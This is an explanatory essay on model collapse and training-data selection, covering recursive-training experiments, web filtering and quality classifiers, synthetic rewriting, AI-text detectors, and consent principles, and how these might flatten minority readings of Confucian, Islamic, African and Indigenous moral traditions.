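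The direction also seems to depend on the model and the data. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ze Wang and co-authors repeatedly trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on its own versions of a balanced set of American news. The model came to favour right-leaning positions.

A drift towards neutral text could flatten a tradition without favouring any side. Inoffensive sentences such as "Confucians value self-cultivation" would survive, while Xunzi's claim that human nature is bad might not. However, the tweets that disappeared were strongly partisan rather than rare, so a mildly stated minority reading might survive better than a forcefully stated majority reading.

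### Several models training on one another's text

On the real web, models train on the output of many other models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether having more models helps. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its part and wrote an equal amount of text. The researchers then shuffled all the output and divided it among the copies again, repeating the process for ten rounds.

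A single model had the lowest perplexity at first but deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started with high perplexity, because each had little training data, but improved over time. Four models had the best average over all ten rounds. When Hodel and West used larger models, with 350 million parameters each, sixteen did best. Replacing 10% of the machine-written text with fresh human text reduced perplexity but hardly changed the best number of models.

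Hodel and West measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is a poor guide to the range of ideas in a model's answers, so their results are narrower than the "knowledge collapse" in their title. They compare their divided system to models built for particular communities, but they split the text at random, so no copy of the model specialised in one community's writing. An experiment that trained one model mostly on Maliki texts and another mostly on Hanafi texts would match the comparison better.

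A few companies supply much of the machine-written text online, so every model could come to describe traditions as the largest supplier's model does. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested this for writing style. Eight models with one to three billion parameters wrote a shared pool of 2,100 short texts. Every model then trained on the whole pool, restarting from its original weights, for five generations. One of the eight, Phi-2, supplied between 12.5% and 90% of the pool.

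The models changed together, but giving Phi-2 a larger share of the pool never brought the others closer to its style than equal shares did. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, it mostly slowed the change, leaving the group about two and a half generations behind a group with equal shares. Human text also slowed the change, and when it made up half the pool, the models drifted 42% less over the five generations than when Phi-2 wrote half and other models wrote the rest.

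When all eight models contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Liu and Han traced this to settings that discourage a model from repeating words. When they removed the settings, function words became more common with each generation and the texts became repetitive. The settings they chose had therefore determined the direction of the drift. Researchers studying moral traditions in this way could easily mistake such an effect for a cultural one.

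The study's results are only slightly reassuring about dominant suppliers. Each model restarted from its original weights, so the supplier's influence could not build up in it. The study also measured style, so it could have missed a model adopting a supplier's claim that all Confucians follow Mencius without copying its prose.

### Rare forms and existing biases

Some experiments tracked particular features of the text across generations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* used the largest models in these experiments, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with seven billion parameters each. In each of ten generations, the model trained on 50,000 passages that its predecessor had written. The paper reports that rare linguistic forms disappeared before common ones, as predicted, along a curve close to the one for human speakers. This supports the idea that rare items are the most vulnerable, but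 a minority reading of a moral tradition can be expressed in ordinary language, such as "Human nature is bad."

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied associations between gender and occupation, which are closer to framing. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies that became the training text for the next round. In one version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. In another, it was given three human-written examples and wrote a complete biography.

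The researchers tested each model on human biographies and had it choose between two professions. For each profession, they squared the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women, then averaged the results. When the same model kept training on its own continuations, this average rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, so training strengthened stereotypes it already had. With complete biographies, the average rose to 18.82 in the second round but fell back to 13.45 by the fifth.

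Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model's general performance deteriorates. They base this partly on perplexity, which kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 42% to 32% with continuations and to 25% with complete biographies. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model trained on complete biographies had lost nearly all its measurable ability on the test by the end.

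Their claim has better support from chains in which each round restarted from the same weights. With continuations, the gap jumped to 17.51 in the first round while the MMLU score stayed at 42%. It later dipped to 14.15 and was 17.92 after five rounds, so most of the increase came from a single exposure to machine-written text. With complete biographies, the gap grew more gradually, to 18.90. A framing could likewise become more common once and then stay at its new level, or keep spreading with each generation. Distinguishing the two requires a chain of several generations.

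*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) reports that training on earlier models' output can reduce performance, fairness and the representation of minoritised groups, even when the original dataset is unbiased. The experiments used highly controlled datasets rather than ordinary web text. *Data Feedback Loops* finds that how much bias is amplified depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A model that over-produces the most common patterns in its training data should therefore amplify a bias much more than one that reproduces them at their original frequency.

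### Evidence that variety can survive

Results are more encouraging when old data stays available. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to that data. The experiment supports keeping old data, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so it can't show how well doing so preserves the variety of human writing.

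Accumulation does not prevent every loss. Kovač and colleagues also kept all the old text, but the generated tweets still deteriorated when a larger share of the data was machine-written. Each of their models trained on a fixed number of texts from the growing pool. Liu and Han summarise research by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues in which this kind of sampling caused gradual degradation. These results fit the view of Schaeffer and colleagues that models can avoid catastrophic collapse and still lose some variety.

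Machine rewriting can make a body of text more varied. In *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) used all 104,761 Danish digital news articles from 2022 to simulate outlets that rewrite competitors' stories with models. They replaced different proportions of the human articles with rewrites by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Llama 4 Scout, and measured how similar the articles on each event were.

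Many Danish outlets reprint text from the same news agency, so their articles are very alike, and machine rewriting made this coverage more varied. Without the agency articles, the human coverage was already more varied. Rewrites of a single source then made it more uniform, while rewrites that combined several sources made it more varied still. The machine-written articles were less similar to other articles on average, but they were more standardised, in that their similarity scores and features such as length varied less.

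The rewrites lost more facts than they added. They contained fewer numbers and fewer named people, places and organisations, and rewrites that combined several sources left out the most. In accounts of a moral tradition, names often show who holds which position. A rewrite that turns "the Malikis recommend it and the Hanbalis require it" into "scholars differ on how important it is" can add variety in wording while removing the two schools' positions.

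This study tests writing and publication, and no model was trained on the rewritten news. It suggests that the effect of machine rewriting depends on how varied the existing texts are. Rewriting could make twenty websites' copies of the same encyclopedia paragraph on ubuntu less repetitive, though it probably wouldn't add Gyekye's objections to Menkiti. But it could make independent essays by twenty African philosophers more alike, even if each essay were rewritten separately.

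### The argument about low-resource communities

Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse will reach low-resource communities much sooner than the web as a whole. They use the term for communities with little text online and for those with too little money or computing power to collect data and train models. Their position paper combines several premises that need separate support.

One premise is that machine-written text can more easily overwhelm a small body of human writing. Experiments that varied the machine-written share of text support part of this, because losses generally grew with the share at lower levels. Jarvis and colleagues give a plausible argument that small communities have higher shares, but they don't measure them. They expect the amount of machine-written text to follow a country's population, because it is cheap to produce, and the amount of human-written text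 to follow the country's wealth. They also accept that high-resource communities might initially suffer more if every community had the same share.

Another premise is that low-resource languages and minority viewpoints are rare in the training data, and that models lose rare material first. The evidence is fairly good for linguistic forms but thin for viewpoints. In a small demonstration, Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate sentences in several languages. Adding these to the human sentences made the text more predictable to GPT-2, most of all in Swedish and Polish. They call the result preliminary. It is weak evidence of collapse because a model's own writing is usually predictable to it, and they do not appear to have retrained the model on the new mixture.

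They also expect dominant viewpoints to become stronger with each generation. The biographies partly fit this, since stereotypes grew stronger in most versions. The political experiments don't fit it well, because a majority view sometimes weakened or reversed, and other models did not shift towards Phi-2's style. Recursive training can distort a corpus in several directions, so it will not necessarily favour the most common view of a tradition.

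In a simplified theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues discuss, reducing error tenfold requires ten times as much human data, but a hundred times as much data if 10% of it is synthetic. A community that can't collect that much might fill the gap with machine-written text, which would add to the problem. None of the language-model experiments described here tests this prediction for a low-resource community.

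Jarvis and colleagues take opposing views seriously. Human languages also pass through generations of learners, which can make them more regular and easier to learn. Repeated training might even filter out some false claims if they have less support in the world than true ones. That argument is weaker for ethics, where observation can't easily settle whether Mencius or Xunzi was right. Jarvis and colleagues also note that a growing gap between rich and poor communities could produce similar losses without model collapse. *Losing our Tail, Again*, another position paper, makes a related argument about machine translation and cultural nuance. Both papers give good reasons to run experiments on smaller languages and traditions, but their arguments can't replace experimental results.

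### The missing experiment

An experiment on moral traditions would need human-written texts in which the share of each interpretation is known. Researchers could begin with Confucian views of human nature and have specialists label each text as giving Mencius's view, Xunzi's, or both. They could then build corpora in which Xunzi's view appears in 50%, 10% or 1% of the texts, much as Kovač and colleagues varied the political mix. Texts that report both views need a separate label because they may best prevent models from reducing the tradition to one view.

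The researchers would vary the share of machine-written text in each corpus, for example at 0%, 10%, 35%, 50% and 90%, while keeping the total amount of text the same. The 0% corpus would include additional human texts to make up the difference. Another corpus could contain machine rewrites that specialists had checked to ensure they preserved every reading. If a model trained on that corpus still gave a narrower account, the cause would probably be machine style rather than missing content.

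The machine-written texts should come from requests people actually make, such as "write a short introduction to Confucian ethics". Many of the experiments above instead gave models the opening of a human text to continue. Proskurina and colleagues found that such continuations usually stayed closer in meaning to their openings than human continuations did. A model given the beginning of an essay on Xunzi will probably write about Xunzi, which would hide its tendency to omit him.

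Fine-tuning creates another difficulty, because any current model already knows about Mencius and Xunzi from pretraining. Researchers could train small models from scratch on corpora they fully control. They could also fine-tune larger models on a newly invented tradition, although the results might not carry over to a real one. In both cases, they should place the texts inside a much larger corpus on other subjects, run several chains with different random seeds, and vary the writing settings that misled the models in Liu and Han's experiment.

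To test for flattening, the researchers would ask each model the same open question many times without naming an interpretation. Scholars of the tradition would mark which interpretations each answer mentions, how much support it gives them, and whether it relies on categories from outside the tradition, such as "virtue ethics". The scholars should not know which model wrote an answer, and the researchers should report disagreements among them instead of averaging their judgments. A second set of questions would name Xunzi directly, to test whether a model that omits him by default can still describe his views or has lost that knowledge.

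Detecting rare readings takes many answers. If a model mentions a reading in 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 has about a one in 20 chance of missing it. With five machine shares, five chains for each share and 300 answers from each chain's final model, the scholars would have 7,500 answers to mark. Another 300 from each of five starting models would bring the total to 9,000. At two minutes an answer, marking one corpus would take 300 hours, which a small team of specialists could manage.

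## How web text is selected for training, and what could protect variation there

Developers discard most of a web crawl, so a training set may contain a higher or lower share of machine-written text than the web does. *Olmo 3* (2025) is probably the most detailed public record of how developers choose what to keep. It documents a family of models from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that releases both its models and its training data. Ai2 began with 104 Common Crawl archives that ran to the end of 2024.

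| Stage | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 reached the final set. Many of the others were copies, spam or pages in languages other than English, but the steps that removed them can also remove a sermon or a commentary.

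### Extraction, rules and language

Extraction software saves a page's main text and drops its menus, code and formatting. It easily handles an explainer published as an ordinary blog post. A sermon that exists only as a video has no text to extract, and a commentary scanned as images needs software that recognises the letters. Some sites load their text only when a reader's browser runs the page. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of text that site owners use to trap or mislead AI crawlers, describes one such site that Common Crawl had stored without its content.

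Ai2 also converted millions of English PDFs into text, which made up 13.6% of the final training mix. Its crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, so a journal article on Xunzi was more likely to be included than a temple's PDF newsletter.

Simple rules then remove pages that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols, or repeat themselves too much. Developers aim the repetition rule at spam, but litanies, call-and-response sermons and many oral stories also repeat phrases on purpose. Nobody seems to have counted how many such texts the rules remove. A typical explainer written by a chatbot should pass these rules easily.

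Ai2 kept only pages that a program identified as English. This step can also remove English pages, as *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) showed for an earlier generation of filters. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran the site and where, and ran another page from the same site through ten filters, four of which identified English. One of the four was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Asian pages scored lowest on all four even when the researchers accounted for topic.

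The programs sometimes mistook English for another language when it contained unfamiliar names. Other pages did mix languages, such as those with an English commentary beside the Arabic or Chinese original. An explainer written entirely in fluent English avoids both problems.

Filtering by English score favored Christian pages. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages that scored highest for English on fastText, the tool Ai2 also used, 31% of the pages by self-described missionaries remained. Real pipelines use looser cut-offs, so the advantage would be smaller. But missionaries also wrote much of the older English literature on Confucian and African ethics, and a strict filter could add to the skew toward their accounts.

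The filters did not generally disadvantage personal sites. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9% of pages by individuals and 28.3% of pages by organisations, partly because many organisations' pages are short or repetitive.

### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier is a small, fast program that scores each page. Developers train it on examples of good and bad text, or on pages that a large model has rated, so their choice of examples largely determines what counts as quality. The older classifiers that Lucy and colleagues tested gave higher scores to pages on the same subjects as their training examples. Those trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia, for instance, gave high scores to news sites.

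Some newer classifiers learned to recognise good text partly from examples that language models wrote or rated. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a set of English and French models, examines the classifier from DCLM, an open research project on training data. That classifier's examples of good text were machine-generated instructions with answers, and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It may therefore favour a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning. Ai2 used the same two sources for its classifier and added two collections of chatbot conversations. IBM's *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with another, whose examples of good text were synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated as educational.

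A machine-written page called "What do Confucians believe?" looks much more like these examples than a sermon transcript does. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such differences in style affect classifier scores. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Three public classifiers then scored both versions of each page on a scale of roughly 0 to 5.

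All three classifiers gave the rewrites higher scores. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, the best known of them, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas tested. Between 5% and 7% of the pages that had scored too low to be included would have passed after rewriting, depending on the classifier. The researchers also asked people to rate 100 pages using the instructions that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given to a language model, and the people's scores were 0.77 points lower than the model's.

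This is good evidence that a model can raise a page's score without adding information. It does not show that classifiers prefer text because a machine wrote it, since a person who rewrote the pages in an encyclopedic style might have had the same success. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) supports the explanation based on style. It reports that existing filters favour structured, knowledge-rich text over social media comments, whether people or models wrote the comments. A clearly organised commentary by a Maliki scholar could therefore score well, while a thread in which Malikis and Hanafis argue about a ruling probably would not, though it may record more of the disagreement.

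Quality scores are also weak evidence of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues scored machine-generated text that one service deliberately fills with errors. DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of it above the threshold for inclusion, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. Other rules in DCLM's pipeline removed nearly all of this text, but because of its format rather than its errors.

A page's quality score can strongly affect how often it appears in the final mix. Ai2 sorted its pages into 24 broad topics and ranked the pages in each topic by quality, so pages about religion are ranked mainly against one another. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each. If 10% of the pages in a topic were machine-written, and these were twice as likely as the others to reach the top 5%, they would make up about 18% of that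 group.

Nobody appears to have run explainers, sermons and commentaries on the same tradition through these classifiers. The test would be cheap, because several are free to download. It would also need to cover other languages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic model, reports that two of its three classifiers found none of the good pages in one human-labelled set. Their overall accuracy on that set was still high, presumably because most of its pages were bad.

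### Copies, paraphrases and the final mix

Removing duplicates probably favors machine-written explainers over primary texts. If ten thousand sites reproduce the same translation of a prayer, a developer who removes exact copies keeps one. But if a model writes ten thousand introductions to that prayer, most will usually remain because their wording differs, even if they all give the same interpretation.

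Ai2 also removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, from within documents, keeping at least one copy of each somewhere in the corpus. A commentary that quotes the *Analects* at length in a standard translation could lose the quotations and keep only the remarks, which could be hard to follow without them. Removing the repeats does prevent a model from learning the same translation thousands of times.

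*Olmo 3* reports that heavily duplicated text tends to be of slightly higher quality, and that its method of removing duplicates discards this signal. Ai2 later repeated documents that its classifier scored highly. As a result, a text that a community has copied many times may appear only once in the training data, while a well-formatted explainer may appear seven times.

Ai2 used benchmark tests to decide how much weight to give each topic. It trained many very small models on different mixtures of topics, measured how well each model predicted the answers to the test questions, and calculated which mixture should do best. That mixture greatly increased the weight of science, mathematics and software. When Ai2 used tests that emphasised other skills, it got different mixtures.

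The same method could protect variation if the tests measured it. A developer could include passages from Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali manuals and check how well each small model predicts them. A mixture that left out one school would then get a worse score. This would measure a model's familiarity with each school's writing, not whether it mentions the school in its answers, so the developer would still need to ask the finished model open questions.

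### What the large developers disclose

Outsiders can't trace these steps for the leading commercial models. Companies usually describe their training data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and model-generated text. They don't generally publish how many pages each filter removed, which examples they used to train their classifiers, or what share of the text on any subject was machine-generated. Lucy and colleagues found some descriptions of filtering too vague to reproduce. Meta used a similar quality classifier for Llama 3, trained on scores from an earlier Llama model, but *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that Meta has not released the training details.

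Companies also run their own crawlers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that these companies don't publish what they fetch or store. A page's absence from Common Crawl is therefore weak evidence that no commercial model has trained on it.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, with a later deadline for older models. The official template covers web crawling and synthetic data, but a summary at that level of detail can't show how many of the pages on Yoruba ethics, for example, were AI-generated.

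### Rewriting web pages to make training data

Developers also put machine-written text into training sets on purpose. They give a model a web page, ask it to write a tutorial, an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers, and train the next model on the result. This text enters training without anyone publishing it as a web page, so counts of machine-written pages don't include it.

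*BeyondWeb* (2025) describes using models to rewrite web pages for training sets of trillions of tokens. The rewriting model puts an existing page into a more useful form, so it does not have to supply the knowledge itself. Weaker models rewrote pages about as well as stronger ones. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares formats for the rewritten text, and one of its tutorial datasets has more than 10 million documents.

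The main pretraining mix for *Olmo 3* was mostly natural text, but in a much shorter second stage, about 58% of the tokens came from sources that Ai2 labels synthetic. Most of these sources cover mathematics, code or reasoning and have little to do with ethics. About 9% of the tokens in that stage were questions and answers that models generated from Reddit discussions and Wikipedia passages. The Reddit material became multiple-choice questions, which normally have one correct answer. A discussion of whether Muslims must pray in congregation could therefore lose its disagreement, unless the question was about which school holds which view.

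Some rewritten and generated text deals directly with moral traditions. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes synthetic pretraining text for Indian languages, and its topic breakdown lists Indian philosophy at 3.3% and Indian culture and religion at 0.9%. For languages with little text online, this kind of data may be the only practical way to train a useful model. But it gives the generating model considerable influence over how later models describe, say, the disputes between schools of Hindu philosophy.

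Very little is known about what rewriting does to rare content. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), rewritten documents contained fewer distinct pairs of neighbouring words than the same number of raw web documents. Wikipedia-style rewrites also formed a mostly separate cluster when the researchers mapped documents by meaning. The study suggests that adding another kind of rewritten text to the original pages could widen coverage, which is plausible if the originals are kept. Word pairs are an indirect measure of rare content, because a text can lose many of them and still name every school of law. The rewritten Danish news articles are more direct evidence, since they named fewer people and organisations than the originals.

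A rewrite can also add claims that aren't in the source page. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite pages faithfully, argues that much of the benefit of less constrained methods comes from knowledge the generating model already has. A model asked to write questions and answers about a page on Xunzi, for example, might add that Confucians believe people are born good. The new document would then contain the standard account even though the source page contradicts it.

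Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, list the effect of synthetic data on bias as an open question. Synthetic data may compound a bias through feedback or make the bias harder to detect. The second possibility is serious for rewritten pages, because a developer who looks up the source will find a human author.

It would be easy to run a basic check that rewriting has not removed the thinkers and schools named on a page. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* already compares rewritten documents with benchmark questions to make sure that test answers have not leaked into the data, and it flagged at most 0.057% of documents. A similar program could compare the names on each page before and after rewriting, and return the page to the model if any had disappeared. Rewriting with this safeguard might even help variation, by turning a rambling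 sermon transcript that the filters would reject into one they accept.

### Filtering with an AI detector

One remedy is to run a detector over the corpus and delete the pages it flags. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pages, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and the detector catches 90% of the machine-written pages but wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. Deleting the flagged pages removes 900 machine-written pages and 90 human-written ones, leaving 100 and 8,910 respectively. The machine-written share falls from 10% to about 1.1%.

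With the same symbols as in the correction for detector error (machine share $p$, catch rate $s$, false-alarm rate $f$), the share that remains is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The result is much worse for some kinds of text. Open Pangram caught only 36% of machine-written pages on the multilingual benchmark. With that detection rate, 6.7% of the pages left after filtering would be machine-written. If half the pages about a small tradition are machine-written, even the detector that catches 90% would leave them as about 9% of the remaining pages.

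A loss of only 90 human pages can still fall heavily on one group of writers. Suppose that 300 of the 9,000 human pages are by insiders who write in English as a second language, and that the detector wrongly flags 10% of these. That would account for 30 of the 90 deleted pages, while the rest of the human pages would lose only about 0.7%. The overall error rate would still be 1%, so reporting only that rate would hide the difference.

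The filter can also remove a rare reading completely, if the detector flags the one site that explains it.

*SynthSentry* (2026) proposes scoring a corpus for synthetic text before training. It notes that strategies for avoiding model collapse by keeping human data assume that developers can tell human text from synthetic text. Its evaluation plan includes reporting false alarms separately for legal, clinical and source-code text, where people write in predictable patterns. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compared books, encyclopedia articles and news, and found that human-written news was the most predictable and the hardest to tell from machine text, though the difference was small. Fatwas and catechisms also follow set forms, so a developer should test a detector on them before using it to delete any.

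For a small tradition, someone who knows it well could check the flagged pages before they are deleted. The detector in the first example flags 990 pages, which would take 16.5 hours to check at a minute each. The reviewer could keep a page that a scholar wrote and a chatbot only corrected.

### Dated archives and provenance marks

Text that a crawler saved before November 2022 can't have come from ChatGPT, so using old archives avoids most of the problem of detecting AI-generated text. A crawl date is better evidence than the date printed on a page, which the site's owner can change. Old archives still contain some machine-made text, because machine translation was already common, but much less than newer crawls do.

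Developers can lose this advantage by accident. When Ai2 found a group of near-identical documents, it kept the most recently crawled one. If a site first posted an essay in 2015 and a crawler saved it again in 2024, the surviving copy may carry only the later date. Recording the date of the earliest capture would solve this with little effort. For encyclopedia text, Ai2 used copies of Wikipedia from March 2023, only a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It doesn't say it chose them to avoid machine-written text.

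A model trained only on old pages would miss recent human writing, such as a young Igbo philosopher's essays, and any Shi'i legal texts that libraries have digitised since 2022. It would also give colonial-era accounts more weight than they would have in a corpus that included new replies to them. Old archives are therefore most useful as a protected part of a corpus that also includes recent pages whose authorship developers have some reason to trust.

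Watermarks could help identify AI-generated text when training data is selected. Some AI companies can watermark a model's text by using a secret key to slightly favour certain words. Anyone with the key can then check whether a text contains suspiciously many of those words. A strict test rarely mistakes human writing for AI text, so it should be fairer to second-language writers than ordinary detectors. But watermarks work poorly in short factual sentences, where a model has little choice of words, and paraphrasing or translating the text can weaken them. They also can't identify text from models whose developers don't use them.

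When a label identifying an author or an AI system is stored in a file's metadata, extraction software may drop it along with the formatting. A missing label does not show whether a person or an AI system wrote the page, because most human-written pages have never had one. Labels would be more useful if developers recorded them before extraction and treated a credible label as a reason to keep a page, without penalising pages that lack one.

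### More weight for sources from within a tradition

Developers can also increase the influence of selected sources by repeating them, which requires a list of good sources but no detector. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 machine-written explainers of a tradition and 100 pages of commentary by its scholars, all of the same length. The commentaries make up 9% of the text. If the developer includes seven copies of each, the maximum that Ai2 allowed for web pages, their share rises to 41%.

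Small size is an obstacle to including a source in pretraining. Ai2 holds that a pretraining source should be large enough to affect the model, and that small but valuable sources are better saved for the next stage. Even its copies of Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied only 0.04% of the pretraining tokens. A library of commentaries with 13 million tokens would make up about 0.0002% of the pretraining mix but 0.013% of the second stage, about 60 times as much. That share is still tiny, though it may be large compared with other text on the same tradition.

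Nobody knows how well such weighting would work. Biderman and colleagues discuss a similar problem with image generators, where training on images that show women in a profession at a particular rate does not make the model show them at that rate. Likewise, a model trained on a corpus that gives Xunzi and Mencius equal shares could still introduce Confucianism with Mencius alone. Biderman and colleagues also cite work suggesting that biases from pretraining can persist through later tuning, which is a reason to try weighting early.

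The choice of sources can also cause flattening. A developer who asks one seminary for a list may get one school's commentaries, and repeating them seven times would make that school more dominant. Using primary texts doesn't avoid the problem, because they rarely record how later readers disagreed about them. A better list would come from several institutions that disagree and include works in the tradition's own languages.

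*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) shows that a large corpus can be made from selected sources, in this case 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. Its team used DCLM's classifier on web pages but set the threshold extremely low to remove only noise, which should let through more plain or oddly structured human writing than a strict cut-off. However, the team also filtered out non-English text when preparing the data for training. The out-of-copyright books include many missionary and colonial accounts, so a corpus can be entirely legal to use and still contain a dominant-culture framing.

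### The CARE principles and the choice to withhold

Giving more weight to a community's own texts assumes that the community wants them in a training set. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. Those who work with the data are responsible for showing how they support those peoples, whose rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage. The Alliance wrote CARE to complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but offer little guidance on who should decide whether to share it.

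Authority to control is the hardest of these for AI developers to satisfy. Ai2's PDF crawler identified itself and obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away. But if a university hosts an anthropologist's recordings of Apache elders, the university controls that file, and the elders' descendants have no say through it. Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, offers labels that describe obligations to such communities. One label marks material that should be shared only in a particular season. A crawler can copy the page without its label, and a training set does not limit the material's use to that season.

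Some communities have built language technology while keeping control of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of the Māori language from its own community and used them to develop speech recognition. It shares the data under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit.

Withholding text protects a community's authority over its knowledge, but it may leave machine-written text as the main public account. Suppose members of an Indigenous nation have 300 pages online, and there are 100 machine-written pages about the nation. If developers agree to the nation's request to leave 200 of its pages out of the training set, the machine-written share rises from 25% to 50%. The same thing can happen to any tradition whose best sites block crawlers, because people who publish machine-written explainers to attract search traffic have less reason to block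 crawlers. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web corpus, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

One reply is that consent matters more than coverage. Outsiders are not entitled to a community's knowledge just because they would describe it badly without it. Those who published a bad account and those who trained on it are responsible for it, and asking the community to correct it by handing over more knowledge would shift the burden to people who did nothing wrong. Lucy and colleagues similarly argue that filtering text out of training data is not always a harm, because some creators never agreed to its inclusion.

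This reply is convincing for restricted ceremonies and for stories belonging to particular families. It is less complete for ordinary teachings, because a poor account also misleads some members of the community. A teenager who grew up far from her relatives may ask a chatbot what her nation teaches about duties to elders, and she had no part in the decision to withhold those teachings. But a larger training set would not necessarily give her a better answer, since models also omit readings that are in their training data.

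Developers can reduce the harm while respecting a nation's refusal to have its pages used for training. They could exclude machine-written pages about that nation, which would lower the machine-written share of the training text about it. They could also train the model to tell users who ask about the nation that it lacks a reliable account, and to direct them to the nation's own website or cultural centre.

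A council that can legally give consent for a nation may not represent every interpretation of its teachings, and those who disagree with the council may have no way to release their own texts. If a Haudenosaunee body approved a public introduction that described only the Great Law, developers would have permission to use it, but the text would leave out followers of the Code of Handsome Lake. A community that wants to avoid this can publish a page that notes the disagreement and lists people to ask about it, without releasing knowledge it wants to keep private.
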